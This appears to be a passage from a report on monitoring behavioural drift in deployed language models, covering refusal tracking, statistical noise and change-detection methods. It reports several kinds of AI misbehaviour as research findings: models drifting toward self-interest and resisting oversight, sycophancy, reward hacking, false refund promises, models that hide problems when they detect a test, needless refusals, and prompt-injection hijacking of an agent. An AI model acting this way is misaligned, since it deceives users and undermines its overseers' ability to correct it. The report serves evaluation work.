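The coding results show why such a change matters even if the model has lost no ability. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran and passed their tests as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, because the June version put formatting marks around its code. With those marks removed, the share rose from 52% to 70%. GPT-4 had become better at these problems, but a customer who ran the code directly would have seen it fail far more often.

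Chen and colleagues also counted how many individual answers changed. GPT-3.5's March and June versions gave different answers to 27% of the questions in an opinion survey. Running the same version twice changed only 2.8% of answers for March and 7.0% for June, so chance explains only a small part of the difference. On a medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by about four percentage points, but 12.2% of its answers changed.

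Open models make it easier to compare versions, because anyone can keep the old weights. In July 2026, an audit of four open model families (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) put 200 questions about truthfulness, bias, toxicity and needless refusals to three successive generations of each. Scores changed from one generation to the next by several times as much as chance alone would produce. Most of the questions came from altered or substitute versions of the usual benchmarks, so the scores mean little outside the audit. But a company has no good reason to assume that an old safety score still applies to a new version. Parikh's results for sycophancy across generations support the same conclusion.

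### Tracking refusals with AI Watchman

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a public system for tracking what models refuse to write about. It uses 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues and asks models to repeat each page's text. It keeps a fixed copy of the text, so later edits to Wikipedia can't affect the results. The system tests OpenAI's separate moderation filter every week, and GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek every two weeks because each round takes about ten days.

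Refusals were rare overall, from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1, but they rose sharply on two subjects. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate for abortion rose from 0% to 20%, and GPT-4.1's reached 30% shortly afterwards. OpenAI had not announced a change to its abortion policy. Texas legislators were debating a bill on abortion medication at the time, but Dai and colleagues say they can only speculate about a connection.

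These percentages are based on at most ten pages per topic, so the increase for Israel was four pages or fewer, and the increase for abortion on GPT-5 was two. AI Watchman requests each page only once per round. To see how much chance affected the results, the researchers reran four pages 100 times each. GPT-4.1 explicitly refused "Abortion" 88 times and never refused a control page on skilled workers. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although the regular rounds had never recorded a refusal of that page.

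The reruns make it likely that GPT-4.1 really was refusing these pages in September. They are weaker evidence that refusals increased, because nobody had run the pages 100 times in August. Dai and colleagues conclude, with suitable caution, that refusals about abortion "did likely increase".

The monitoring method can create apparent changes too. AI Watchman detects refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't repeat", which the researchers collected from each model's first round. If an update makes a model refuse in new words, the recorded rate may fall even though the model refuses as often as before. The researchers also changed their procedure on 15 August, when they began shortening pages that a model had refused as too long and asking again. GPT-4.1's rates before and after that date are therefore not directly comparable, though both increases came later.

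### ChatGPT-5 in August and October

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues studied how ChatGPT responds to people who are sliding into delusions or conspiracy theories. Another model, Kimi K2, played the user in 56 conversations of 20 turns each, covering 14 scenarios with both ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 through two interfaces. Graders counted harmful behaviours, such as flattery or reinforcing a delusion, and helpful ones, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help.

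One of the researchers, Sam Paech, had run the same 14 scenarios in mid-August 2025 for his own benchmark, SpiralBench. ChatGPT-5 then showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour through the API, the connection that software uses to reach a model. In early October, the ratio was roughly reversed.

A change in the procedure or the grading probably didn't cause this reversal, because it would likely have affected ChatGPT-4o's results too, and those stayed roughly the same. Such a large reversal is also hard to attribute to chance, but fourteen conversations per model on each date are too few to measure its size well.

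Kirgis and colleagues write that the version had remained the same, but their evidence does not establish this. They used the name `gpt-5-chat-latest`, which OpenAI provides so that developers can reach the model currently used in ChatGPT. OpenAI may have put new weights behind that name in September. They found that a product can change greatly in two months under one name, and a company that uses a "latest" name should expect this.

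### Political answers from week to week

Frequent tests can help show when a model's behaviour changed. *Changing Tunes*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for 36 weeks on 200 questions about political topics. The models stayed generally neutral, but their answers moved slightly to the right, often when a new version was released. The study therefore measured differences between versions as well as changes under a single product name.

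The models also hedged more over time, which complicates the result. If a model starts slightly left of centre and just becomes less willing to commit, its average position will move right. A tester would need to score hedging and political direction separately to tell increased hedging from a change in political views.

A shorter study, *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), repeated its questions on different days in the weeks before the American midterm elections of November 2026. It measured drift as the average absolute difference between the scores a model gave the same item on two dates. For judgments of presidential actions, most of the difference appeared within a day. As the gap between the dates grew from one day to 25, drift increased by only 0.06 to 0.14 points for most models, reaching between 0.46 and 0.62 for Gemini and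 the Claude models. A tester who compared only the first and last days might have mistaken the whole difference for a gradual change of opinion.

Mistral was the exception. Its drift rose from 0.67 to about 1.0, mostly because of a single mid-month change to its system. Two tests a month apart would have detected the rise but could not have shown that it came in one step.

Collecting answers over a long period shows how a system changes only if someone compares the answers by date. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) acknowledges that nearly all of its analysis combines answers from different dates to study other trends.

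### One dated version, a year apart

Facchini tested whether a dated version of a model stays the same by sending identical prompts to the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1 on 14 September 2025 and again exactly a year later. The prompts asked the model to read a startup's pitch and a profile of its founder, then decide whether to invest and how much. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name, pronouns and university varied, giving 216 profiles with 25 replies to each.

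Both times, the model offered more money to founders from Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua than to those from less prestigious universities. The gap shrank from about €17,000 to €13,000, or from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations of the amounts offered. An advantage for founders with French names disappeared. The nine effects that Facchini measured had changed as a group (p = 0.005), although no single change passed the strictest test. When Facchini repeated the experiment five weeks later, the university gap was 0.38 standard deviations, almost the same as in September 2026. This makes ordinary variation between runs a less likely explanation for the change over the year.

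Even so, Facchini can't tell from the replies whether OpenAI changed how it served the model or substituted a different model under the same name. The 2025 records also don't include the version name that OpenAI's system returned, so the only evidence that Facchini tested the same version both times is the code that sent the requests.

A year between tests can also be too long. Claude Fable 5.1's university gap grew from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations in five weeks. That change was larger than GPT-4.1's over the whole year, and it did pass the strict test.

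Facchini tested four models in 2025 but could later retest only GPT-4.1. Google and Mistral had retired theirs, and DeepSeek's was no longer available through the service Facchini had used. All the successors still favoured founders from prestigious universities, but sometimes in a different way. DeepSeek's old model funded these founders and others at fairly similar rates, but gave the favoured founders about €30,000 more. Its successor funded the favoured founders much more often, while the gap in amounts between funded founders from the two groups fell to about €9,000. An auditor who checked only the amounts would have concluded that the bias had shrunk.

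This matters for regulation. In New York City, an employer can rely on a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year, but providers promise at most six months' notice before changing or retiring a model, and some promise none.

The shortest interval comes from Chishti and colleagues, who gave 25 programming prompts to several Claude models. A database function written by Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. They suggest that Anthropic had changed something without notice, but accept that normal randomness can produce such differences. They ran each prompt only three to five times. If an unchanged model writes a safe function 80% of the time, three safe runs one day and at least one failure in three the next will occur about a quarter of the time.

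One proposal is that companies set requirements for each kind of risk, such as valid formatting in every reply, and block any update that fails to meet them. This works when a company can choose when to switch versions. If the provider changes a model without notice, the same tests can only detect failures afterwards.

### The case for continuous monitoring

Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, want researchers to question many models daily or weekly and keep a permanent record of the answers. Their article, published by the Carnegie Endowment in August, gives four reasons with the acronym DEEP:

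- Models are dynamic, because their answers vary by chance and providers change them.
- Their answers are ephemeral, and most disappear without a public record.
- Providers embed models in larger systems, whose filters and tools affect what users see.
- Products increasingly personalise answers using what they have stored about each user.

The second reason is the most persuasive. A researcher who wants to know in 2028 what chatbots told voters in 2026 can't go back and ask, because the provider will have changed or retired the models. A single audit covers only its own date. According to Metaxa and Engler, GPT-5's refusals about abortion rose and then returned to their earlier level after a week, and an annual audit would almost certainly have missed the increase. The example also shows the weakness of the evidence from AI Watchman, which Metaxa helped to build, because the increase came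 from two pages, each of which the system had requested only once.

The last two reasons support testing real products more than they support testing often. A monitor that sends questions to a bare model every day will still miss the effect of a user's stored history.

### Cost

Metaxa and Engler estimate that each prompt must be repeated 15 to 25 times to get a reliable result. With 20 repetitions, one round of AI Watchman would need 62,420 requests per model instead of 3,121, and a year of fortnightly rounds would need about 1.6 million. Metaxa and Engler ask AI companies to provide cheaper access, and foundations and universities to provide shared infrastructure.

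A smaller set of questions would also help. A monitor could ask a few hundred important questions many times and the rest once, then rerun any whose result changes. It would still miss some changes among those asked once, as AI Watchman did with "Anti-abortion movements". The travel company has an easier task because it needs to monitor only its own assistant on the subjects its customers raise.

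### Questions that developers know

AI Watchman's and Parikh's questions are public, so they could enter a model's training data, or a developer could tune its model to do well on them. Metaxa and Engler don't discuss this problem, which also affects public benchmarks. It is a particular problem for a monitor, because a model that has learned the questions may appear to improve steadily while its behaviour elsewhere stays the same.

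A model needs new training to learn the test questions, so such learning can't explain a change in a version whose weights really are fixed. For other comparisons, a tester can keep some questions private and check whether results on the public and private questions move together. If only the public results improve, the developer may have trained the model on the public questions. The private questions aren't fully private, because the provider receives every question the tester sends. Chen and colleagues reduced the risk that models had already trained on their coding questions by choosing 50 recent problems, but using new questions in each round would make the rounds harder to compare.

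### The API and the consumer product

Most monitors use the API because software can send thousands of requests through it. Kirgis and colleagues also tested ChatGPT's chat interface, with research assistants copying each message by hand. In the chat interface, ChatGPT-4o showed about half as much harmful behaviour as through the API and suggested outside help 40 times as often. ChatGPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in the chat interface than through the API. Someone who tested only the API would therefore have overestimated how much ChatGPT-5 had improved on ChatGPT-4o, even though OpenAI provides these API models to represent what ChatGPT users get.

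AI Watchman approximates ChatGPT by combining refusals from a GPT model with flags from OpenAI's moderation filter. This is a reasonable guess at how the product works, but it leaves out ChatGPT's own instructions and memory. Kirgis and colleagues used temporary chats, so they couldn't study memory either. Testing by hand is too slow to do every week at scale. A practical compromise is to monitor the API continuously and check a small sample in the product each month, to see whether the two still differ by the same amount.

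### Finding the cause

Metaxa and Engler concede that their data can't prove why a model changed. An outsider who sees more refusals can't tell whether the provider retrained the model, edited its instructions or added a filter. The timing may suggest a motive, as with the Texas bill, but with 421 topics under observation, some change will often coincide with a news event.

Comparing systems can rule out some explanations for a change in results. When GPT-4.1 began refusing more pages about Israel, GPT-5 and the moderation filter did not, so a change to that filter or to OpenAI's policy for all its models is unlikely to be the cause. Testers can also include an open model run on their own computer with fixed weights and settings. If its results change too, the problem lies in the test, for example in a judge model that the provider has updated.

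Providers could make it much easier to find out why test results changed. Facchini wants every reply labelled with the version that produced it, and a new audit whenever a model changes instead of once a year. A version label would show that a model had been replaced, but not that an instruction had been edited or a filter added, unless the provider recorded those changes too.

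## How can a real change in behaviour be told from noise?

Suppose the travel company's assistant follows the refund rules in 88% of test conversations in June and 84% in July. Before looking for a cause, the company needs to know how much the figure would vary between test runs if nothing had changed.

### Where the noise comes from

A model's replies vary from run to run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified. Scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run, so a gain of two or three points from a single run may be luck. Scores still varied when the researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero.

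The servers can cause variation even at that setting. A provider processes many customers' requests together, and the number of requests in a batch can affect how the chip rounds its sums. Willison (2025) quotes a paper by the company Thinking Machines that gives this as the main reason identical requests get different answers. Agents' results also depend on the machine they work on. Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports a six-point difference on one coding benchmark between the set-ups with the most and the least computing resources.

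The choice and wording of the questions also affect the result. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates this effect from the model's own randomness, because the two need different remedies. If the company asks the same questions repeatedly, the model's randomness averages out, but a set that happens to contain too many angry customers stays unrepresentative.

Judge models add their own errors. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, points out that the usual error estimates leave out the variation that comes from the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions. Collecting more data then narrows the interval around a value that would be different with another judge, so a "95%" interval contains the true value less often as the data grows.

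### Comparing a model with itself

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured the noise before looking for changes. The paper uses two test batteries of 30 questions, with each question written in six wordings. The self-interest battery tests whether a model declines resources or influence that its task doesn't require. The other tests whether it accepts being stopped or modified. A third battery has 35 harmful requests from HarmBench, without rewordings. Another language model classifies each reply as aligned or not aligned.

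Every model version answered every question twice. The true difference between two samples from the same version is zero, even if the judge is biased, because the same bias applies to both. Kaplan calls this comparison a null test. Across 40 combinations of version and settings, the two self-interest scores typically differed by about three points. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, as expected by chance. The interval excluded zero in one case for accepting oversight and in none for harmful requests.

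A null test can also expose faults in the experiment. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) includes, as a control, a way of speeding up a model that provably leaves the distribution of its replies unchanged. During development, this control revealed two defects that would otherwise have looked like losses of quality.

To compare two versions, Kaplan paired their answers to each question and resampled by question group. A computer drew 30 groups at random from the original 30, so that some appeared more than once and others not at all, and took all six wordings of each. It calculated the difference between the versions, repeated both steps 10,000 times, and reported the range containing the middle 95% of the results. Drawing single replies instead would have treated six similar answers as six independent pieces of evidence.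 In some comparisons the similarity tripled the variance, so three replies gave about as much information as one independent reply.

The judge's inconsistency accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability in these comparisons, and most of the rest came from the models' own randomness. Adding questions would therefore improve precision more than using a better judge. These percentages exclude the error Messing describes, because one judge with one set of instructions scored all the replies.

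### The smallest change a test can detect

A test could pass every null test and still be useless, since a judge that gave every reply the same mark would always produce a difference of zero. So Kaplan also created changes of known strength. He fine-tuned two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 medical questions and replaced a rising share of the correct answers with subtly harmful ones. He compared each result with a version trained only on correct answers, because harmless training changes a model too. Training on correct answers alone lowered Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests by 19 percentage points.

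The minimum detectable change is the smallest true change that a test would detect 80% of the time. A result counts as significant at the 5% level if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of results to pass that mark, the true change has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, so

minimum detectable change = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE = 2.8 × SE.

Here are three of Kaplan's values, in percentage points:

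| Comparison | Self-interest | Accepting oversight | Harmful requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen with reasoning, 75% harmful training against 0% | 3.2 | 5.7 | 14.7 |
| Qwen without reasoning, 25% against 0% | 8.0 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Llama, 0% against the original model | 10.8 | 11.3 | 19.6 |

With reasoning on, Qwen gives the aligned answer to about 95% of the self-interest questions, so its answers vary little and small changes are detectable. Llama does so about 63% of the time, so its results vary more by chance. The harmful-request battery is the least precise and would usually miss a ten-point fall in refusals.

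The second row shows how to use these figures. With a 25% harmful share and reasoning off, Qwen's self-interest score was 4.7 points lower than after correct advice alone, but 30 question groups can reliably detect only 8.0 points. If the true change was 4.7 points, the test had only about a 38% chance of detecting it. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of groups, so detecting 4.7 points 80% of the time would take

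30 × (8.0 / 4.7)² ≈ 87 groups.

The result was not significant, but the model may still have changed. The 90% interval ran from a fall of 9.2 points to a rise of 0.3. Kaplan turns such intervals into an equivalence bound, the smallest symmetric range around zero that contains the whole interval. Here the bound was ±9.2 points, so the test could have missed a large change. Another measure suggests that the model did change, since it gave harmful answers to 8% of medical questions it had not seen in training, compared with none after training on correct advice. With reasoning on and a 75% harmful share, the bound was ±2.9 points, which rules out a large change in that setting.

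Detecting a change in a rare behaviour takes a much bigger sample. For example, distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each version. Some published rates are this low and come from only a few questions, so they cannot show that a particular model has changed.

With enough questions, a test will detect changes too small to matter. In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) count a change as a behavioural shift only if it exceeds a threshold suited to the behaviour and its use. In their example, three successive versions of a medical assistant recommend urgent care in 85%, 90% and 20% of emergencies. With a threshold of ten percentage points, only the drop from 90% to 20% counts as a shift.

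### The same model with reasoning on and off

Kaplan's main result concerns Qwen, which can reason before it answers or reply directly. The first two rows of this table give the change in aligned self-interest answers, in percentage points. The last row gives how far the model's activations moved along a power-seeking direction, as a share of the movement after fully harmful training. Kaplan took these readings with the code Nghiem and colleagues published for their monitor.

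| Harmful share of the training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-interest, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Self-interest, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Harmful medical answers, reasoning off | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |
| Internal power-seeking reading | 20% | 49% | 71% | 94% | 100% |

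Testing the 75% version with reasoning on would have shown almost no change. With reasoning off, the same weights gave 30 points fewer aligned answers, and the internal reading had already moved most of the way. Llama, which has no reasoning phase, also changed clearly, by 19 points at a 75% share.

A little reasoning removed most of the difference. In a separate run of the 75% version, aligned answers fell by 21 points without reasoning and by 5 points after 256 tokens of it, even though the reasoning was usually cut off before it finished. When Kaplan replaced the reasoning with 256 tokens of repeated dots or a repeated sentence, the fall was 15 points, compared with 23 without reasoning in that run, though the benefit of such filler is less certain.

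The model does not seem to have planned harm and then written a harmless answer. At the 75% share, only 6 of 349 replies had misaligned reasoning followed by an aligned answer. Kaplan suggests that the training examples, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers directly. Reasoning may also give the original safety training more influence over the answer. Training on examples that include reasoning could test the first idea, but he has not done this.

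The internal readings also have weaknesses. Training on correct advice alone moved the power-seeking reading, and the further shift from adding harmful answers was about half as large. Yet the correct advice did not make the model's answers about self-interest less aligned, so anyone who saw only the reading might have raised a false alarm. Repeating the fully harmful training with a different random starting point also changed some readings by about 20% of the full shift. Such readings therefore need to be compared with those from a harmlessly trained version of the model, ideally over several training runs.

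Outside evaluators should test with reasoning both on and off where the provider allows it, because this reveals much of what the internal readings show without access to the weights. If a provider shortens a model's reasoning to save money, a tendency that entered the weights long before may suddenly appear in the answers. In a record kept over months, the tendency would then seem to have begun on the day the setting changed.

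The study is a single-author preprint on two small models. He induced the drift on purpose, tested three tendencies only in chat, and trained most of the versions once. A person checked only 20 of the judge's labels. He ran the reasoning-on tests on different servers, and the original model's scores differed between them by up to about three points, which is far too little to explain a 30-point gap. Nobody yet knows whether reasoning has the same effect in large commercial models or after an ordinary update.

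### False alarms

If a monitor tests 100 topics every week at the 5% significance level and none of them has changed, it will raise about five false alarms a week, or 260 a year. Even a monitor that tests a single topic has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year of independent weekly tests.

Testing each of the 100 topics at the stricter 0.05% level keeps the chance of any false alarm in a given week to at most 5%. But it also raises the minimum detectable change from 2.8 to about 4.3 standard errors. A battery that could detect a change of 8.0 points can then detect only changes of at least 12.3 points, and would need about 2.4 times as many questions to detect an 8.0-point change again.

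*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes the same trade-off and suggests controlling the false discovery rate, the share of alarms that are false. The standard method ranks the topics by p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if nothing had changed. To keep the expected rate to 10% among 100 topics, it flags ten topics if the tenth-smallest p-value is below 1%, or twenty if the twentieth is below 2%. This suits a team that can investigate a few false alarms but not hundreds.

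Repeating a flagged test with new replies from both versions also helps, provided the old version is still available. Otherwise the monitor compares the new replies with the same baseline, and if that baseline was unusually low or high by chance, the false alarm will tend to recur.

Picking the largest of many changes exaggerates its size. In a preliminary run covering seven tendencies, Kaplan found that self-interest had worsened by about 18 points after fully harmful training, while the average over all seven had hardly moved. Because he had chosen self-interest for its large change, he wrote new questions for the main study, and the estimate fell to 12 points. A monitor that reports only the topic that changed most each month exaggerates changes in the same way.

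### Finding when a change began

Many monitors compare the latest few hundred results with a baseline and repeat the test whenever a new result arrives. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) tested this method on simulated streams in which nothing changed. It raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams on one dataset and 67% on another. *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* (2026) explains that the usual corrections for multiple tests don't apply directly, because consecutive tests share most of their data.

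Change-point methods are designed for this situation. One of the oldest, CUSUM, adds up small deviations until together they become convincing. If zₜ is this week's deviation from the normal rate, in standard deviations, the running total for a rise is

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k),

and the alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold h. The allowance k lets the total fall back to zero when nothing is happening. Suppose k is 0.5, h is 4, and the assistant's refusal rate rises permanently by one standard deviation. The total then grows by about 0.5 a week and crosses the threshold after about eight weeks. A weekly test at the 5% level would take about six weeks on average, but it would also give a false alarm every 20 weeks. CUSUM, watching for both rises and falls, gives one about every 168 weeks if the weekly results are independent. The last week in which the total was zero is an estimate of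 when the change began, which the company can compare with the provider's release notes.

A threshold that gives no false alarms in a small trial may give many on new data. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) ran CUSUM on 12 artificial measures at once, with thresholds that had produced no false alarms in two trial series. On new data without any change, each measure gave a false alarm in between 4% and 58% of the series, and at least one of the 12 did so in 98.5%. A strict threshold may instead miss nearly all real changes. In a replay described by *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), the best monitor detected only 6.7% of changes when the researchers limited false alarms to 5%. Performance in that study declined from the first turn of a conversation, so there was no stable period to use as a baseline.

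Li uses a newer method based on betting. The monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets on each new score that something has changed. If nothing has changed, the bets make no profit on average, and the probability that the money ever grows to 20 units is at most 5%. A team can therefore check as often as it likes and report a change when the money reaches 20 units. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) applies the idea to streams of text, where classic methods work poorly because they require knowledge of what the data looked like before the change.

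### Comparing whole distributions

A single rate can stay the same while other replies change. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, put the same request to a model many times, sort the replies by meaning and compare the resulting distributions. One of their measures is the total variation distance,

D = ½ · Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|,

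where pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of reply type i before and after. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common.

Suppose the travel assistant kept to the refund rule in 80% of disputes, gave way in 10% and called a colleague in 10%. If it now keeps to the rule in 70% and calls a colleague in 20%, the distance is 0.1. If it instead gives way in 20% and calls a colleague in 10%, the distance is still 0.1, though the company would be much more worried. Garcia-Lorite and Merino accept that a distance doesn't show whether a change is bad. In practice, the distance is also almost never zero, even when the assistant hasn't changed. Two samples of 100 replies from the unchanged assistant would be about 0.06 apart on average, so the company first has to compare such samples with each other.

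*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model has changed by comparing the probabilities behind its replies. Before a model chooses a token, it computes a probability for every possible one, and some providers disclose the highest of these. The researchers send the letter "x", ask for a single token, and compare the average log probabilities from two periods. To judge whether a difference could be due to chance, they pool the results, repeatedly split them at random into two groups, and count how often the groups differ by at least as much as the two periods did.

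The test could detect a single step of fine-tuning in small models that the researchers had altered themselves. Checking a model every hour would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints, the connections through which providers serve models, and flagged 37 suspected changes over more than four months. They had no independent record of real changes, so they set a strict threshold of 12 standard deviations above each endpoint's recent average. The two providers that replied to their questions would not share details.

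This test is better at detecting a change than at showing whether it matters. New hardware can shift the probabilities without any effect a customer would notice, while a change that affects only the length of replies may not affect the first token. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on one large gateway disclosed the probabilities, so *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) looks for cheap tests that need only the replies.

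### When the judge changes

If a provider updates the judge model, scores can fall even though the product hasn't changed. To tell a change in the judge from a change in the product, Li uses an anchor set, a fixed collection of replies that people have already rated. The current judge rescores one of these replies after every few new ones. Changes in the product can't affect the anchor replies, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings shifts, the judge must have changed.

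Li tested this with a real change of judge, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which moved average scores by at most 0.07 on a 0-to-1 scale. With 200 anchors and one rescored after every five replies, the betting method caught the change in 97% of streams on one dataset and 83% on the other. A carefully calibrated method related to CUSUM caught it in 8% and 40%, respectively. The betting method needs many anchors. With 50, and one rescored after every 20 replies, it caught the change in only 7% of streams.

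Li also gave the judge stricter instructions, which lowered most of its scores and made the product appear to get worse. The method attributed the drop to the judge in 110 of 120 streams on one dataset and in all 120 on the other. In half of these streams the product really had got worse too, but the method by design attributes the drop only to the judge. A team that gets this result still has to retest the product with a judge it trusts.

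For occasional tests, a cheaper solution is for the travel company to keep every reply and, in July, have the same judge score the June and July replies together. Kaplan argues that the judge then doesn't have to be as capable as the model it scores, because errors it makes equally on both versions cancel out. But the errors may not be equal. If the new version writes more politely, the judge may score it more leniently, as in Chouldechova and colleagues' example of a judge that was equally accurate on two systems but favoured one. A null test can't reveal this bias, since both of its samples come from the same version. To detect it, the company would have to ask people to score some replies from each month without telling them which month they came from.

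## Which kinds of change does each method detect, and how do they work together?

The table below matches eight kinds of change with the methods that would probably detect them. Entries marked "argued" rest on reasoning, without an experiment or a documented case.

| Change | Method most likely to detect it | What repetition adds | Earlier finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gained or lost | Benchmark, in the same harness each time | The date and pace of the change | The best SWE-bench Pro score rose 57 points in eight months |
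| Shift in an everyday tendency | Behavioural evaluation | A check that the shift exceeds normal variation between runs | ChatGPT-5's ratio of harmful to helpful behaviour roughly reversed between August and October 2025 |
| New exploitable weakness | Red teaming with new attacks | Saved attacks show whether a repair holds, but can miss new weaknesses | Tailored attacks beat most of 12 published defences, including two that had stopped nearly all of a fixed set |
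| Rare failure in ordinary use | Behavioural evaluation on real or replayed conversations | A larger sample, which lowers the upper limit on the failure rate (argued) | An audit of replayed conversations exposed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 |
| Behaviour confined to one context | Behavioural evaluation or red teaming in many contexts | Little, unless the contexts change too (argued) | A model that looked aligned in chat-like tests misbehaved in agent tasks |
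| Internal change that answers do not show | Interpretability, or sometimes behavioural evaluation with reasoning off | The training checkpoint at which the change began | Kaplan's Qwen model answered almost as before with reasoning on, while an internal reading had moved most of the way |
| Change in settings or tools | Any of the three output-based methods, on the deployed system and a fixed version | A date to compare with the provider's release notes (argued) | GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 98.6% in another |
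| Failure that appears only over long tasks | Behavioural evaluation or red teaming with tasks lasting hours (argued) | A record of whether failures increase as agents work for longer (argued) | OpenAI discovered such failures when its staff used a long-running model |

The evidence is strongest for gains in capability. METR, for example, used repeated benchmark scores to estimate how fast Anthropic's models are improving. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that an index of those scores has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). A single score could not have shown this acceleration. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

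The evidence for the entry on internal changes comes mainly from small models that researchers had altered on purpose. The entry on long tasks has even weaker evidence, because OpenAI found those failures through use and nobody has shown that a test would have found them first.

### From one method to the next

Evaluators can use one method's findings to decide where to apply the next. Suppose the travel company compares its assistant's messages with the log of tool calls and finds that in 14 of 20,000 conversations, the assistant promised a refund it never requested. The comparison shows that the failure happens, at a rate of roughly 0.07%, but 14 cases are too few to tell when it happens.

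A red team takes those conversations and varies one thing at a time, such as the customer's tone or how the booking database responds. It finds that the assistant makes false promises in 30% of conversations where the database is slow to respond, and almost never otherwise. The company's earlier tests had missed this because the test database always responded immediately.

The company can now track the failure with a repeated test. If it runs 200 conversations with a slow database on each version, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, or a tenth of the failure rate. To measure the original 0.07% rate with the same relative precision, it would need about 122,000 ordinary conversations. To estimate how many customers are affected, the company also has to know how often the database is slow in real use.

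Interpretability might help to find the cause. The company rents its model, so it would have to ask the provider to check whether the model's activations indicate that the refund is still pending when the assistant promises it. If they do, the model had the information and reassured the customer anyway. If they don't, the harness may never have passed on the request's unfinished status, which the company can fix itself. This step is the least dependable, since internal tools helped the investigator in AuditBench on some models and hindered it on others. Rewording the database's messages and running the test again would be easier and might be enough to find the cause.

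After the repair, the company reruns its 400 benchmark questions to check that the assistant still gets the refund rules right. It should also test conversations in which a refund is on its way, because an assistant that never confirms refunds would pass the test for false promises but be no use to customers who are waiting for one.

OpenAI followed part of this sequence with its long-running model by turning failures from internal use into tests and rerunning them with new safeguards. The work can also start with red teaming. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI at first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent through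 text the agent reads, and this worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session. Testers who examined only the software, or only the model, would probably have underestimated the danger.

### When methods miss the same problems

Nanda's case for combining several imperfect methods depends on how much their misses overlap. The probability that two methods both miss a problem is

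P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

Suppose a system has 100 problems and each of two methods misses 30. If the misses are independent, the second method misses 30% of the problems the first one missed, so both miss 9. If it instead misses 80% of them, both miss 24. The second method still finds 70 problems, but only six are new because the first had already found the other 64.

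Evaluators who don't know about the overlap may think they have found nearly everything. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times. The same calculation for problems is

estimated total = (found by first × found by second) / found by both.

With independent misses, the two methods have 49 finds in common, and the estimate is 70 × 70 / 49 = 100, which is correct. With the overlapping misses, they have 64 in common, and the estimate is about 77. The methods have found 76 different problems between them, so the evaluators would conclude that about one is left, when there are actually 24.

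Adding more methods may not help either. Suppose the model hides 20 of the 100 problems whenever it recognises a test, and each method independently misses one in eight of the other 80. Each method misses 30 in total, two together miss about 21, and four miss just over 20. Adding more methods can't bring the total below 20 unless one of them can find the hidden problems even when the model recognises the test.

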